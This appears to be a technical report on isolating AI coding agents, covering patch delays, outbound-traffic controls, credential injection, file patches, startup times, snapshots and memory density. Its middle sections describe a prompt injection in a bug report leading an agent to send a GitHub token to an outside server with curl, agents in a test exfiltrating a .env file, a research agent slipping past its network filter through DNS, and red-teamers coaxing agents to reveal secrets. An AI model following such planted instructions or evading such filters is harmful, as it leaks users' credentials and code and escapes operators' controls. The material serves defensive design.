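Google released fixes for four serious V8 flaws in its September notice 10 to 18 days after they were reported, but took 33 days to release a fix for the exploited one. Release times vary more for other parts of Chrome. The notice for Chrome 152 included a critical graphics flaw that an outside researcher had reported five months earlier. In October, Google released a fix for the flaw reported by OpenAI Codex Security within five days.

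Cloudflare can install a V8 fix by replacing and restarting a single program. An operator usually has to restart the whole machine to install a new host kernel, which stops every sandbox on it, but some fixes can be applied to a running kernel.

How soon an operator can restart a machine depends on how long the agents' work lasts. If the machine runs only 50-millisecond snippets, the operator can stop sending it new ones and restart it almost immediately. If it runs coding sessions that may last eight hours, the operator has to wait for them to finish, unless they can be suspended or moved elsewhere.

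Regulators' deadlines are longer than this. CISA gave organizations until September 18 to deal with the V8 flaw published on September 3, according to stack.watch's *Type confusion in V8* (2026). Since September 11, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report, though not to fix, an exploited flaw within 24 hours, according to Constantin's *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (2026).

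Patch speed can matter as much as the number of flaws, because total exposure is proportional to both. If there are *f* usable flaws a year, and each exposes *n* tenants and remains unpatched for *d* days after a fix is available, the total exposure is *f* × *d* × *n* tenant-days a year.

Suppose a process holds 1,000 tenants' isolates, V8 has four usable flaws a year, and the operator installs each fix within a day. The yearly exposure is 4 flaws × 1 day × 1,000 tenants = 4,000 tenant-days. If a machine holds 500 tenants' microVMs and its kernel has one usable flaw a year, but the operator takes two weeks to restart the machine, the exposure is 1 × 14 × 500 = 7,000 tenant-days, despite a quarter as many flaws. Restarting within two days would reduce it to 1,000.

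These inputs are illustrative and leave out the time before a fix exists. The V8 flaw that took Google 33 days to patch would add 33,000 tenant-days for the 1,000 isolates, even if the operator installed the fix immediately. An operator can reduce this exposure before the patch only by putting fewer tenants behind each boundary or by adding a second boundary that the same flaw doesn't break.

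## Network access, credentials and files that pass through the boundary

An attacker who can mislead an agent often doesn't need a flaw in the boundary. A coding agent needs permission to download packages, log in to a code host and change files, and it can misuse these permissions even when the kernel, the hypervisor and V8 work correctly. Wang and Zheng warn about the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Confining a single process can't separate the three, because one legitimate step often needs them all.

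### A stolen token and an unbroken microVM

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a Firecracker microVM with full internet access. The environment variable `GH_TOKEN` holds a token that gives read and write access to the company's private GitHub repositories. A user asks the agent to fix a bug reported by a stranger. In the report, the stranger asks the reader to run a "diagnostic" command that sends the token to `collect.example`.

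If the model follows the instruction, the harness runs the command in the guest. The shell fills in the token, and `curl`, a program for making web requests, opens a connection. The guest's kernel queues the packets for its virtual network card, Firecracker passes them on, and the host sends them. The attacker can now use the token on another computer to copy the private code. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the operator deletes the microVM.

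Changing the boundary changes only the route by which the token leaves. In a container, the host's kernel handles the connection directly, and in gVisor, the Sentry's network code handles it. In an isolate, the code calls `fetch()` and the runtime sends the request. The microVM still protects the host and the other tenants, but it doesn't protect the token, because the operator had already put the token inside.

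TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a similar leak in a test from September 2026. The testers built a fake project with a `.env` file containing API keys and told agents running on Claude models to attack their sandboxes. They turned off approval prompts to test only what each sandbox enforced. Claude Code's built-in sandbox resisted attempts to write outside the project, but the agent used `curl` to send the entire `.env` file to an outside server. Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new domain, so turning off the prompts may explain why the network was open.

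### Blocking outbound traffic, then allowing some of it

The simplest control is to block every outgoing connection unless a rule allows it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on agents by the company's red team. Missing network limits were one of four recurring failures. Where the limits were strict, the team had to work through the agent's chat instead of connecting to its machine, which was slower and less reliable.

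The network block also has to cover DNS, the system that turns domain names into addresses. If a program looks up `SECRET.collect.example`, the lookup normally reaches the server responsible for `collect.example`, so the domain's owner learns the secret even if the program never connects to it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the agent's network filter didn't cover.

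*Tracekit Box*, an open-source system from October 2026, avoids this by giving its microVM no network card. The guest can exchange data with the host only through Firecracker's socket device, and a proxy on the host makes any outside connections. A separate program called the signer checks each connection, each command started from the host and each changed file against a policy, and signs a record of the decision. If the signer stops responding, the system refuses new commands and connections.

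When npm tries to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`, which the operator has allowed, the proxy looks up the address itself. It refuses private addresses and the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a server can often obtain credentials. After the signer approves the connection, the proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so a hostile domain owner can't substitute another one after the check. It also checks that the server name at the start of the encrypted connection matches the requested host.

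The stolen token's destination, `collect.example`, isn't on the list. The connection would wait up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and fail if no one did. The proxy doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone approves it, since the lookup could carry data.

An attacker can still steal data through an allowed domain. A coding agent usually needs access to GitHub, where the attacker can also have an account. A malicious instruction could include a token for that account and tell the agent to upload private code there. *Tracekit Box* gives another example in Go's public package proxy, which fetches packages from whatever address the caller names, so it can relay data to the attacker's domain.

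An operator can also limit how long a sandbox has network access. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows a sandbox that can reach GitHub and npm while it downloads a project and its packages, then loses all web access. This works best if the harness finishes the installation before the agent reads the bug report. The time limit doesn't stop a malicious package from running a script during installation.

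### Rules on methods and paths

Finer rules can separate uses of the same domain. Sandlock, the process sandbox, can allow requests by HTTP method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending), host and path, so a developer could let a command read one repository on `api.github.com` and refuse every other request. Sandlock's supervisor sends the connection to a local proxy, which reads the request's headers and applies the rules.

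Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it before it can check the contents. To do this, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, which must trust the authority that issued it. Decryption is optional in Sandlock, and without it the rules for encrypted traffic cover only the destination. Sandlock looks up the address of each allowed host once, at the start, and keeps it. This prevents an attacker from changing the address later, but it also makes rules such as "any subdomain of example.com" impossible.

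Cloudflare's virtual machine sandboxes pass each request through an outbound Worker, a small program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The developer can write any rule in JavaScript, such as one that allows only GET requests. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), the developer can change these rules while the sandbox is running.

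A rule that allows only GET requests mainly protects the outside service from changes. It does little to prevent leaks, because a program can put stolen data in the address it requests.

### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

Network limits alone don't keep a credential secret. NVIDIA's red team often obtained credentials through the chat window even when it couldn't get a direct connection. The team set up ordinary-looking tasks that failed, and gradually led the agent to "discover" that a secret was causing the failure and show the secret in the chat.

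*Tracekit Box* keeps the real token on the host. The variable in the guest contains only a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters. The operator ties the real token to exact hostnames and to one request header, the one that normally carries a login. When a request to `api.github.com` has the placeholder in that header, the host's proxy replaces it with the token. If GitHub's reply repeats the token, the proxy removes it before the guest can read it.

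The "diagnostic" command would therefore send the attacker a worthless placeholder at most. In the project's tests, the intended server received the real value, and the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in a different header.

The proxy now handles both the secret and hostile input, so mistakes in it are serious. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws in Tracekit Box, six of them in the proxy. One flaw could have let an oddly written request carry the real token to another site. The developers fixed all nine, but nobody has yet tested the system by telling a capable agent to escape from it.

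Cloudflare offers the same control over network requests from V8 isolates and virtual machines. Varda and colleagues explain that a Dynamic Worker's `globalOutbound` setting can name a function that inspects, changes or blocks each request and adds a key. An outbound Worker does the same for a virtual machine and can use a different key for each sandbox. Cloudflare compares this with giving the agent an identity token to exchange for short-lived access to a service. Such tokens limit the damage from a leak, but many services don't support them.

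A misled agent can still use a token that it cannot read. If the token allows deleting branches, the proxy will attach it to the agent's request to delete one. NVIDIA therefore recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which the operator revokes when the task ends. Nono, an open-source process sandbox, narrows permissions further by giving each tool call its own limited set, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026).

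### Files that enter and changes that leave

Mounting a folder read-only prevents the agent from changing it, but the agent can still read everything there, so the operator has to leave secrets out of the folder or hide them. TNG Technology Consulting found that the Linux version of nono, which uses Landlock, could not block an individual `.env` file inside an allowed folder. TNG's own container sandbox blocked the file by putting an empty device in its place.

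*Tracekit Box* copies the project into the microVM without its `.git` folder or common credential files. The copy is read-only, and an empty writable disk on top collects every change to the project. When the job ends, the system turns the contents of that disk into a patch, a list of changes to each file. Changes elsewhere in the microVM disappear.

The operator then decides whether to apply the patch. The host checks that Git would parse the patch the same way its own software does, and asks the signer about every file before writing any of them. Some files need explicit permission, including GitHub workflow files, which GitHub may run automatically after the next upload, possibly with credentials the agent never had. If writing fails partway, the system reports which files it changed but doesn't undo the changes.

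NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is stricter about files that configure the agent. It recommends blocking the agent from changing them, even with the user's approval, because hooks and helper tools often run outside the sandbox.

Rules about file names can't detect a backdoor in ordinary source code, so someone still has to read the patch. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on repositories, are read-only by default and return their work as comments or pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting. People probably pay more attention to one review at the end than to hundreds of approval prompts along the way, but a long patch can still tire a reviewer.

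### Functions in place of raw web requests

A filter for web requests has to determine what each request does before allowing it, which is hard. For example, GitHub's GraphQL API receives both harmless queries and destructive commands as POST requests to the same path, so a rule based only on method and path can't distinguish them.

Varda and colleagues argue that it is easier to give the agent a few functions that do only what the developer wants. The harness could offer `openPullRequest(title, patch)` and set the repository itself. With direct network access turned off, code in the isolate couldn't delete a branch or specify another repository.

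This approach also works with a full Linux machine. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a design in which a read-only agent requests operations and a separate process with the necessary permissions carries them out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that the system can limit the number of operations and remove secrets from the output. But this filtering may miss private information that the agent has reworded, and a pull request to a public repository would publish it.

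The developer has to write and maintain each function, and existing tools such as `git` won't use them. That is reasonable for an agent that performs a few known operations, but much harder for one that may need any command-line program.

The three designs put these controls in different places:

| | Dynamic Workers | Sandlock | Tracekit Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | V8 isolate | Process | Firecracker microVM |
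| Network | None, or the developer's code handles each request | Rules on destination, method and path | Allowed hosts, with human approval for others |
| Credentials | The harness or request handler adds them | File rules can hide stored keys | The host's proxy replaces a placeholder |
| File changes | Only through functions the harness provides | The user merges or discards them | A patch, with a decision on each file |

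### The same limits over different boundaries

Controls on network access, credentials and files are largely independent of the type of isolation boundary. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that limit an agent to chosen folders and hosts. One uses WebAssembly, another Apple's container software and the third QEMU, but all three follow the same protocols.

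*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a Kudelski Security comparison from November, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Nono and Nvidia's OpenShell rely on operating-system rules such as Landlock, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. According to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), OpenShell can limit a particular program to certain hosts and HTTP methods. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox keep real credentials outside the guest, although *Tracekit Box* lists Microsandbox among the sandboxes that lack this feature.

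In TNG Technology Consulting's test, none of the four sandboxes blocked every attack. Nono needed careful configuration to restrict the network. TNG's container had a locked-down network, but the agent could delete files inside the container, though this didn't harm the host. TNG reported that its OMAC wrapper, which asks the user about files, hosts and commands, protected the `.env` file and blocked access outside the project. TNG made two of the four sandboxes and designed the attacks, so the results are better evidence of particular gaps than of which sandbox is best.

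### Broken tools and configuration work

Much of the difficulty comes from programs that don't expect a proxy. Warski (2026) points out in *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat* that Docker Sandboxes needs custom certificates inside the sandbox to replace credentials in encrypted traffic. A program that accepts only one particular certificate will refuse the connection. By default, Tracekit Box's proxy reads only unencrypted web traffic and connections to hosts with a credential, which limits this problem but also means it inspects less.

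*Tracekit Box* does not support SSH, so the many developers who use SSH to connect to GitHub would have to switch to HTTPS. Sandlock ran Python, `make`, Node.js and the test program pytest without changes once Wang and Zheng had granted access to temporary folders, but they have not yet tested a wide range of tools.

Running an agent that a product doesn't support takes more work. To run the agent Command Code in Docker's microVMs, Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, had to write a configuration package from scratch, including the rule for adding the agent's key.

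Sandboxes can prompt users to approve hosts missing from the allowed list, but these prompts bring back the fatigue that sandboxes were meant to reduce. Remembering approvals would mean fewer prompts, but NVIDIA advises against it because an attacker could exploit an earlier approval. Tracekit Box includes ready-made lists for npm, Python packages and GitHub, which avoid many of the prompts.

Network trouble was a common complaint among the developers Prasakis surveyed. A frustrated developer may allow every domain, which lets a misled agent send private code anywhere. If the token stays outside the sandbox, an attacker at least can't steal it and use it later.

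## Startup time, warm pools and snapshots

Using a new sandbox for every task keeps one task's files and tokens away from the next, but the agent has to wait for each sandbox to start. Published startup times range from about a millisecond to more than 17 seconds, depending on what has to start and which parts of the wait the tester counts.

### The parts of a cold start

When a harness asks a hosted service for a new container to run a Python script, the service first chooses a machine. DeepSeek's platform samples a few suitable machines at random and takes the least loaded, which stops a burst of requests from landing on one machine. If the chosen machine doesn't have the container's image, it downloads and unpacks the image. The machine then creates the isolation boundary and starts Python, which loads the libraries the script needs. If the operator runs the harness inside the sandbox,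 the harness has to start as well.

Some boundaries skip several of these steps:

| Step | Restricted process | V8 isolate | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a machine | Not on a laptop | Usually the harness's own machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch an image | No | Only the script and its packages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create the boundary | Load the rules | Create a heap | Namespaces, control groups and mounts | The same, plus the Sentry | Monitor, memory and devices |
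| Boot a kernel | No | No | No | The Sentry starts as an ordinary program | Yes |
| Start a language runtime | Yes | No, V8 is already running | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Setting up the isolation boundary is often a small part of startup time. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container with three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) took 17.4 seconds to be ready on a machine that held none of its image. Downloading the package layer over a one-gigabit connection and unpacking it took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds.

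Python can be slow to load packages even when the image is already on the machine. Sivaraman and colleagues also imported packages one at a time from a large image of the kind that notebook services use. Each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, and Python spent more than half of that time compiling the package's source code. With the code compiled in advance, each import took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) cites a similar result for Node.js, where starting the application accounted for much more of the overhead than starting the sandbox around it.

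### Who measured what

The 125 milliseconds reported for Firecracker in 2020 covers only the boot. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) instead measures both the whole launch from scratch and the final request to the monitor alone, after the network adapter and other parts are ready.

*Nanvix* (2026) compares several boundaries on one server. It measures the time from when a client sends a request to a small web server that isn't running yet to when the reply arrives. Firecracker took 1,055 milliseconds, more than eight times the 2020 figure, partly because this measurement includes setting up the network and starting the web server. One of the systems tested is the new operating system that the paper presents, so its developers may have tuned the others less carefully.

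Alchemy's *Benchmarking Cloudflare Containers vs AWS MicroVMs* (2026) covers 700 starts on hosted services. Alchemy, which makes a tool for deploying software to both clouds, tested a 15-line web server and opencode, a coding agent of about 100 MB. It timed each start until the program answered a real request. An untimed start came first, so the results exclude the time taken to first distribute the image.

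ComputeSDK's *Burst TTI Benchmark* starts 100 sandboxes at once on each of 38 services and times how long each sandbox takes to run its first command. The only third-party measurements of isolates cited here are from Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare*, and they were taken in local development rather than on Cloudflare's live network.

| Boundary | Startup | Who measured it | What started | Clock |
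|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | *Nanvix* | Small web server | Request to reply |
| Process under Sandlock | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng, its developers | `/bin/echo` | Launch to exit |
| V8 isolate | 1 ms | Lumenize | Very small script | Creating the isolate |
| V8 isolate | 8 ms | Lumenize | 500 KB of code | Creating the isolate and loading the code |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng | `/bin/echo` | Launch to exit |
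| gVisor | 161 ms | *Nanvix* | Small web server | Request to reply |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | *Nanvix* | Small web server | Request to reply |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | *Nanvix* | Small web server | Request to reply |
| AWS MicroVM, from a snapshot | 2.7 s | Alchemy | Small web server | Request for a sandbox to first reply |
| AWS MicroVM, from a snapshot | 3.4 s | Alchemy | opencode | Request for a sandbox to first session |
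| Cloudflare container | 1.7 s | Alchemy | Small web server | Request for a sandbox to first reply |
| Cloudflare container | 10.5 s | Alchemy | opencode | Request for a sandbox to first session |
| E2B microVM | 1.1 s | ComputeSDK | One command | Request for a sandbox to first successful command |
| Container, image not on the machine | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues | Python with three packages | Start of download to end of imports |

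*Nanvix* and Alchemy both timed Firecracker microVMs resuming from a snapshot, but *Nanvix* measured 69 milliseconds and Alchemy measured 2.7 seconds on AWS. The AWS figure also includes network time and the time the service takes to handle the request, which a test on a single server avoids.

Median start times can hide long waits. In Alchemy's test, the slowest 5% of small web servers took at least 23.9 seconds to start on Cloudflare and at least 3.2 seconds on AWS. But Alchemy started Cloudflare's containers ten at a time and AWS's microVMs one at a time, because a new AWS account can launch only five a second. The heavier load may have caused some of Cloudflare's slow starts.

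Independent tests don't always agree. LogRocket measured 2.4 seconds to create a sandbox on Modal and 2.8 on Blaxel, while ComputeSDK's medians were 0.64 and 0.36 seconds. E2B was the fastest of the three in LogRocket's test but the slowest in ComputeSDK's. ComputeSDK times whatever the service does after a request, so a service that keeps sandboxes ready in advance can score well even if it starts new ones slowly. A single benchmark is a poor basis for choosing between services whose times are close.

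### "100x faster" than which container?

Varda and colleagues claim that an isolate starts about 100 times faster than a typical container. They give "a few milliseconds" for the isolate and "hundreds of milliseconds" for the container, without naming a container, an image or a test. If an isolate takes 3 milliseconds, the ratio depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative | Startup | Compared with a 3 ms isolate |
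|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 23 times as long |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 54 times |
| Docker running `/bin/echo` | About 260 ms | 87 times |
| Cloudflare container with a small web server | 1.7 s | 570 times |
| Cloudflare container with a coding agent | 10.5 s | 3,500 times |
| Container whose image isn't on the machine | 17.4 s | 5,800 times |

The claim is about right for a new Docker container that runs a trivial program from an image already on the machine. It understates the difference in startup time for Cloudflare's own containers, which run inside virtual machines, and overstates it when the alternative resumes from a snapshot.

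A container that is already running can respond faster than a new isolate. *Nanvix* measured 0.39 milliseconds for a request to a web server already running in gVisor. But that server may still hold data from an earlier task, which a new isolate would not.

A hundredfold faster startup speeds up the whole task by less than a hundredfold, because the code still takes the same time to run. If startup takes *s* and the code runs for *r*, startup's share of the total is *s* / (*s* + *r*). For a 50-millisecond snippet, that share is 6% with a 3-millisecond startup, 71% with 125 milliseconds and 98% with 2.5 seconds. A container that starts in 300 milliseconds finishes the snippet after 350 milliseconds, while an isolate that starts in 3 milliseconds finishes after 53, which is 6.6 times faster.

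The difference matters even less when the model's delay is included. If the model spends two seconds writing the snippet, a 125-millisecond startup makes the whole step only about 6% longer. A 2.5-second startup more than doubles the step's length, which a user would notice.

A 3-second startup is about 0.3% of a 17-minute coding session, but startups take five minutes in total if the harness opens a new sandbox for each of 100 commands.

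### Downloading only the files a container reads

Image downloads are a particular problem when thousands of sandboxes start together. DeepSeek's training jobs can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, and the images and other files its sandboxes used in one week came to more than 130 TB. A machine can't store them all, and within a job, half of the container images each serve three containers or fewer, so caching images on the machine helps little.

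In the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read only 4% to 13% of the downloaded data. The JavaScript image was 9.6 GB, and its programs read about 0.4 GB.

DeepSeek therefore mounts an image before downloading its contents. Each machine keeps a local copy of the image's index, which lists the files and where their data is. When a program reads a file, the kernel fetches the necessary blocks from shared storage, along with some neighboring blocks to avoid many small requests. New files and changes go to the machine's own disk.

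Huang and colleagues tested this with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten machines, using real evaluation tasks and images of several gigabytes:

| | On-demand loading | Full download first | Images already on the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish all tasks | About 35 minutes | Over 60 minutes | About 35 minutes |
| Data written to disk per machine | About 700 GB | Over 1,600 GB | About 600 GB |

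Full downloads delayed container creation for the first 20 minutes. The times include the agents' work, so the gain isn't only in startup. Downloads also compete with running agents for the disk and processor.

In a separate DeepSeek test, the tasks took 79 minutes when each sandbox had to unpack its code and tools from a compressed archive. Mounting the same files as a read-only layer cut this to 45 minutes.

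These results depend on unusually fast storage. Each of DeepSeek's storage servers has 20 solid-state drives and two 400-gigabit network connections. On a slow network, a program would pause more often when it opened a file for the first time. An operator with only a few images could keep them on every machine.

### Warm pools

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that an operator starts before anyone asks for them. When a request arrives, the service hands over a waiting sandbox and starts a replacement, so the user waits only for the handover. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's Kubernetes service can hand out 300 sandboxes a second per cluster this way, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

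The sandboxes use memory while they wait. If requests arrive at a rate of λ per second and a replacement takes *t* seconds to start, the pool needs at least λ × *t* sandboxes. At 300 requests a second and two seconds per replacement, it needs at least 600. If each holds 256 MB, the pool uses about 150 GB, and uneven demand requires more. Google reduces this memory use by keeping some of the reserve as suspended virtual machines, which cost less to keep but take longer to resume.

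A pool also works only if the operator can predict what the next task will need. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 sets of task files, far too many to keep a sandbox ready for each. Huang and colleagues add that preparing images early makes the downloads happen sooner but doesn't reduce the amount of data downloaded.

Reusing sandboxes saves more startup time but weakens isolation. DeepSeek runs short, independent tasks in existing containers, then cleans up what each task left behind as best it can. This is reasonable for the company's own coding exercises but would be risky for a service with hostile tenants, who could try to leave something behind for the next customer.

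An operator can also start preparing a sandbox before the model has finished writing the command that needs it. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system called SpecBox, which monitors the model's reply as it arrives and predicts when the agent will need a sandbox.

### Sandboxes created per second

For large bursts, the number of sandboxes a service can create each second matters as much as the time each one takes. One unit of DeepSeek's platform has sustained more than 5,000 creations a second, or about 31 for each of its 160 or so machines. *Cross-cloud infrastructure innovation for the agentic enterprise* (Mehta and Sambi, 2026) gives Google's rate as 300 a second per cluster, as do Royal and Hockin. Neither Google post gives the size of the cluster, so the two companies' rates per machine can't be compared.

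A service that can create 5,000 sandboxes a second could create 8,192 in under two seconds. At 300 a second, it would need 27 seconds, and a new AWS account limited to five microVMs a second would need 27 minutes. AWS raises that limit on request. Varda and colleagues say Cloudflare doesn't limit the overall rate for isolates.

Agents may start work slowly even when a system creates containers at a high rate, because each new container may still have to fetch files and import libraries while thousands of others do the same.

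### Starting from a snapshot

To take a snapshot of a microVM, the monitor pauses it and saves its memory, processor registers and device state. A new monitor can later load this state and resume the microVM from the same instruction. If Python and the harness were running when the operator took the snapshot, they are already running in every microVM restored from it.

To build a MicroVM image, AWS starts the customer's program once, waits until it is ready and saves a snapshot, from which every later sandbox resumes. In Alchemy's test on AWS, opencode took only 0.7 seconds longer to start than the small web server. On Cloudflare, where each container started the program from the beginning, the difference was 8.8 seconds. Cloudflare now offers container snapshots in a public beta, but these save only files, so the program still has to start again.

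Loading a snapshot's whole memory can be slow, so many systems load each page when a program first accesses it. The sandbox starts sooner but pauses repeatedly during its first task. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* cites a study that loaded the pages an earlier run had used, which cut this delay by a factor of 3.7.

Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 gVisor snapshots of different sizes and found that the time followed a straight line:

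*restore time* = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × *size in MB*

A 32 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.42 seconds and a 500 MB one about 1.9 seconds. Putting every common Python package in one snapshot would make all tasks wait for packages that most tasks don't use. A separate snapshot for each combination of packages avoids that wait, but the 1,308 combinations in the study's test scripts took up 279 GB.

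Readie, the system in the study, keeps a small set of shared snapshots. For each script, it estimates the time to restore each snapshot and import any missing packages, then picks the snapshot with the lowest total. With 61 snapshots and a 20 GB limit, it started scripts about as quickly as the 1,308 separate snapshots did. With a 15 GB limit, startup averaged about 0.8 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for one large shared image.

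The average rose to 1.9 seconds for scripts from a source that Readie hadn't used in planning. It is also hard to predict which packages an agent will need, because in 31% of the sessions in the study, the agent imported new packages after its first step. A snapshot can also change a script's behavior, because some packages modify others when Python imports them, and the snapshot may include such a package even if the script doesn't import it.

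### Copied secrets and random numbers

Sandboxes that start from the same snapshot begin with identical memory. If an application seeds its random number generator before the operator takes the snapshot, two copies may generate the same login token, and a customer who receives the token in one sandbox could use it in the other.

AWS tells developers to create unique identifiers, secrets and random values only after a microVM has started, and lets them run code at that point to reset anything that should differ between copies. They may also need to reopen network connections made before the snapshot. *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) explained that Linux could refresh the kernel's random number generator after a virtual machine was copied, but that other generators and identifiers stayed the same, so developers still have to check the libraries they use.

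Any password or private file in memory ends up in the snapshot and in every sandbox started from it. An operator should take a shared snapshot before any customer's data or credentials enter the sandbox. Pausing and resuming a single customer's session is safer, since only one copy continues, but the operator still has to protect the snapshot.

### Copying a running sandbox

Some agents try several solutions from the same starting point, or go back when one fails. A coding agent may have spent minutes installing packages and loading data, and repeating this for every attempt would be wasteful.

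In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how long existing microVM sandboxes take to save and restore their state during such a search. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore, and CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. In the existing systems they tested, managing saved states took 39 to 51% of the total time, yet an average step changed only about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of its files.

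DeltaBox saves only the changes. After each step, the kernel makes a frozen copy of the agent's process that shares its memory with the original. When either process writes to a page, the kernel gives it a private copy of that page. DeltaBox also makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the model is writing its reply. Restoring a saved state takes 1.9 milliseconds, and the share of time spent managing states falls to 1 or 2%.

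DeltaBox is this fast only while the frozen processes stay in memory. If it removes one to free space, it restores the state from disk in about 9 milliseconds. DeltaBox also needs a modified kernel module, which some operators can't install.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building on gVisor. gVisor's Sentry already keeps the records of files, processes and connections, so it can copy them without help from the host's kernel. In a test with an agent using chip-design software, copying a session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and running several copies used 31 to 72% less memory. The old method saved the program's state to a file and restarted the program, so an agent using a simpler program would gain less.

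Fast copies share more than separate sandboxes do. DeltaBox's frozen processes and their copies share a kernel, and all copies in TimeTravelContainer share one supervising program and one pool of memory. This sharing suits several attempts by one customer's agent, but an operator serving different customers would need a separate boundary around each customer's copies.

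## Memory use and the number of agents per machine

A coding session holds its memory even while the agent waits, so a machine running many agents often runs out of memory before processor time.

### A simple model of density

Suppose a machine has an amount of memory *M* left once its own system software is running. Each sandbox uses *b* for the isolation boundary, such as a guest kernel and a virtual machine monitor, and *a* for the agent's own programs and data. Part of this memory, *s*, may hold something that other sandboxes also use, such as a single copy of the Python libraries. The number of sandboxes that fit is then roughly

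*N* = *M* / (*b* + *a* − *s*)

With 100 GB of usable memory and nothing shared, the effect of a larger boundary depends on how much the agent itself needs:

| Agent's own memory | Sandboxes with a 5 MB boundary | Sandboxes with a 100 MB boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 10,000 | 952 | 10.5 |
| 50 MB | 1,818 | 667 | 2.7 |
| 200 MB | 488 | 333 | 1.5 |
| 1 GB | 100 | 91 | 1.1 |

A twentyfold difference in memory overhead matters a great deal for a script that adds up a column, but hardly at all for an agent that compiles a large project. *Nanvix* illustrates the first case with a test that started sandboxes until they had used 1 GiB of memory. That memory held 3.5 times as many ordinary processes as even minimal virtual machines, which implies that the virtual machine boundary used about 2.5 times as much memory as the program inside it.

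Choosing a value for *a* in the model is difficult because an agent's memory use changes from second to second. The operator could use the average, the peak or something in between.

### How much memory an agent uses

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code in containers on 144 software-engineering tasks and recorded its memory use every second. The harness alone used about 185 MB. When Claude Code ran tests or installed packages, total memory use typically rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two, then fell back. In the most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged only 264 MB.

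On a machine with 128 GB of memory, an operator who reserves 2 to 4 GB for each agent can run only 32 to 64 agents. If every agent used 264 MB all the time, about 480 would fit. The processor was much less of a constraint, because the agents' use averaged 8 to 13% of one core.

A fixed memory limit doesn't solve this well. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a limit set at the peak leaves more than 90% of the memory unused, while a limit set at the average leads the kernel to kill processes during a burst, which can destroy the agent's work so far. The right limit for a task is also hard to predict. Peak memory use ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, and the number of exchanges with the model was almost no help in predicting how much a task would need. Many agents also ran the same tests repeatedly, which in the worst case left 502 MB of memory occupied.

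Lighter work needs much less memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a plain Ubuntu container with Python and a few scientific libraries, mostly to answer questions about mathematics, science and long documents. Each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of the memory on a 2 TB machine.

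An isolation boundary that uses 100 MB would triple the idle memory of one of these containers. It would increase the memory use of an idle Claude Code container by about half, and that of a container running a 2 GB test by only 5%. Moving the harness out of the sandbox frees 185 MB there, but the harness still needs that memory elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's machines in production

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, provides the best public evidence on large-scale operation. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, and describe these as demonstrated figures, not hard limits. Normal loads are lower, with daily peaks of 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs on one machine in early 2026.

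Such densities are possible because agents spend most of their time waiting. About 90% of both the containers and the microVMs used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time they requested. But the sandboxes also hold their memory for a long time. Their median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, close to the twenty-minute coding session used here for comparison.

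One unit of the platform has about 250 TB of memory across nearly 160 machines, or about 1.6 TB per machine. Dividing this among 3,200 containers gives roughly 0.5 GB each, and dividing it among 800 microVMs gives roughly 2 GB each. These are inferred upper limits on average memory use per sandbox, assuming that the crowded machines had an average amount of memory. Actual use was probably lower, since the host also needs memory and some may have been free.

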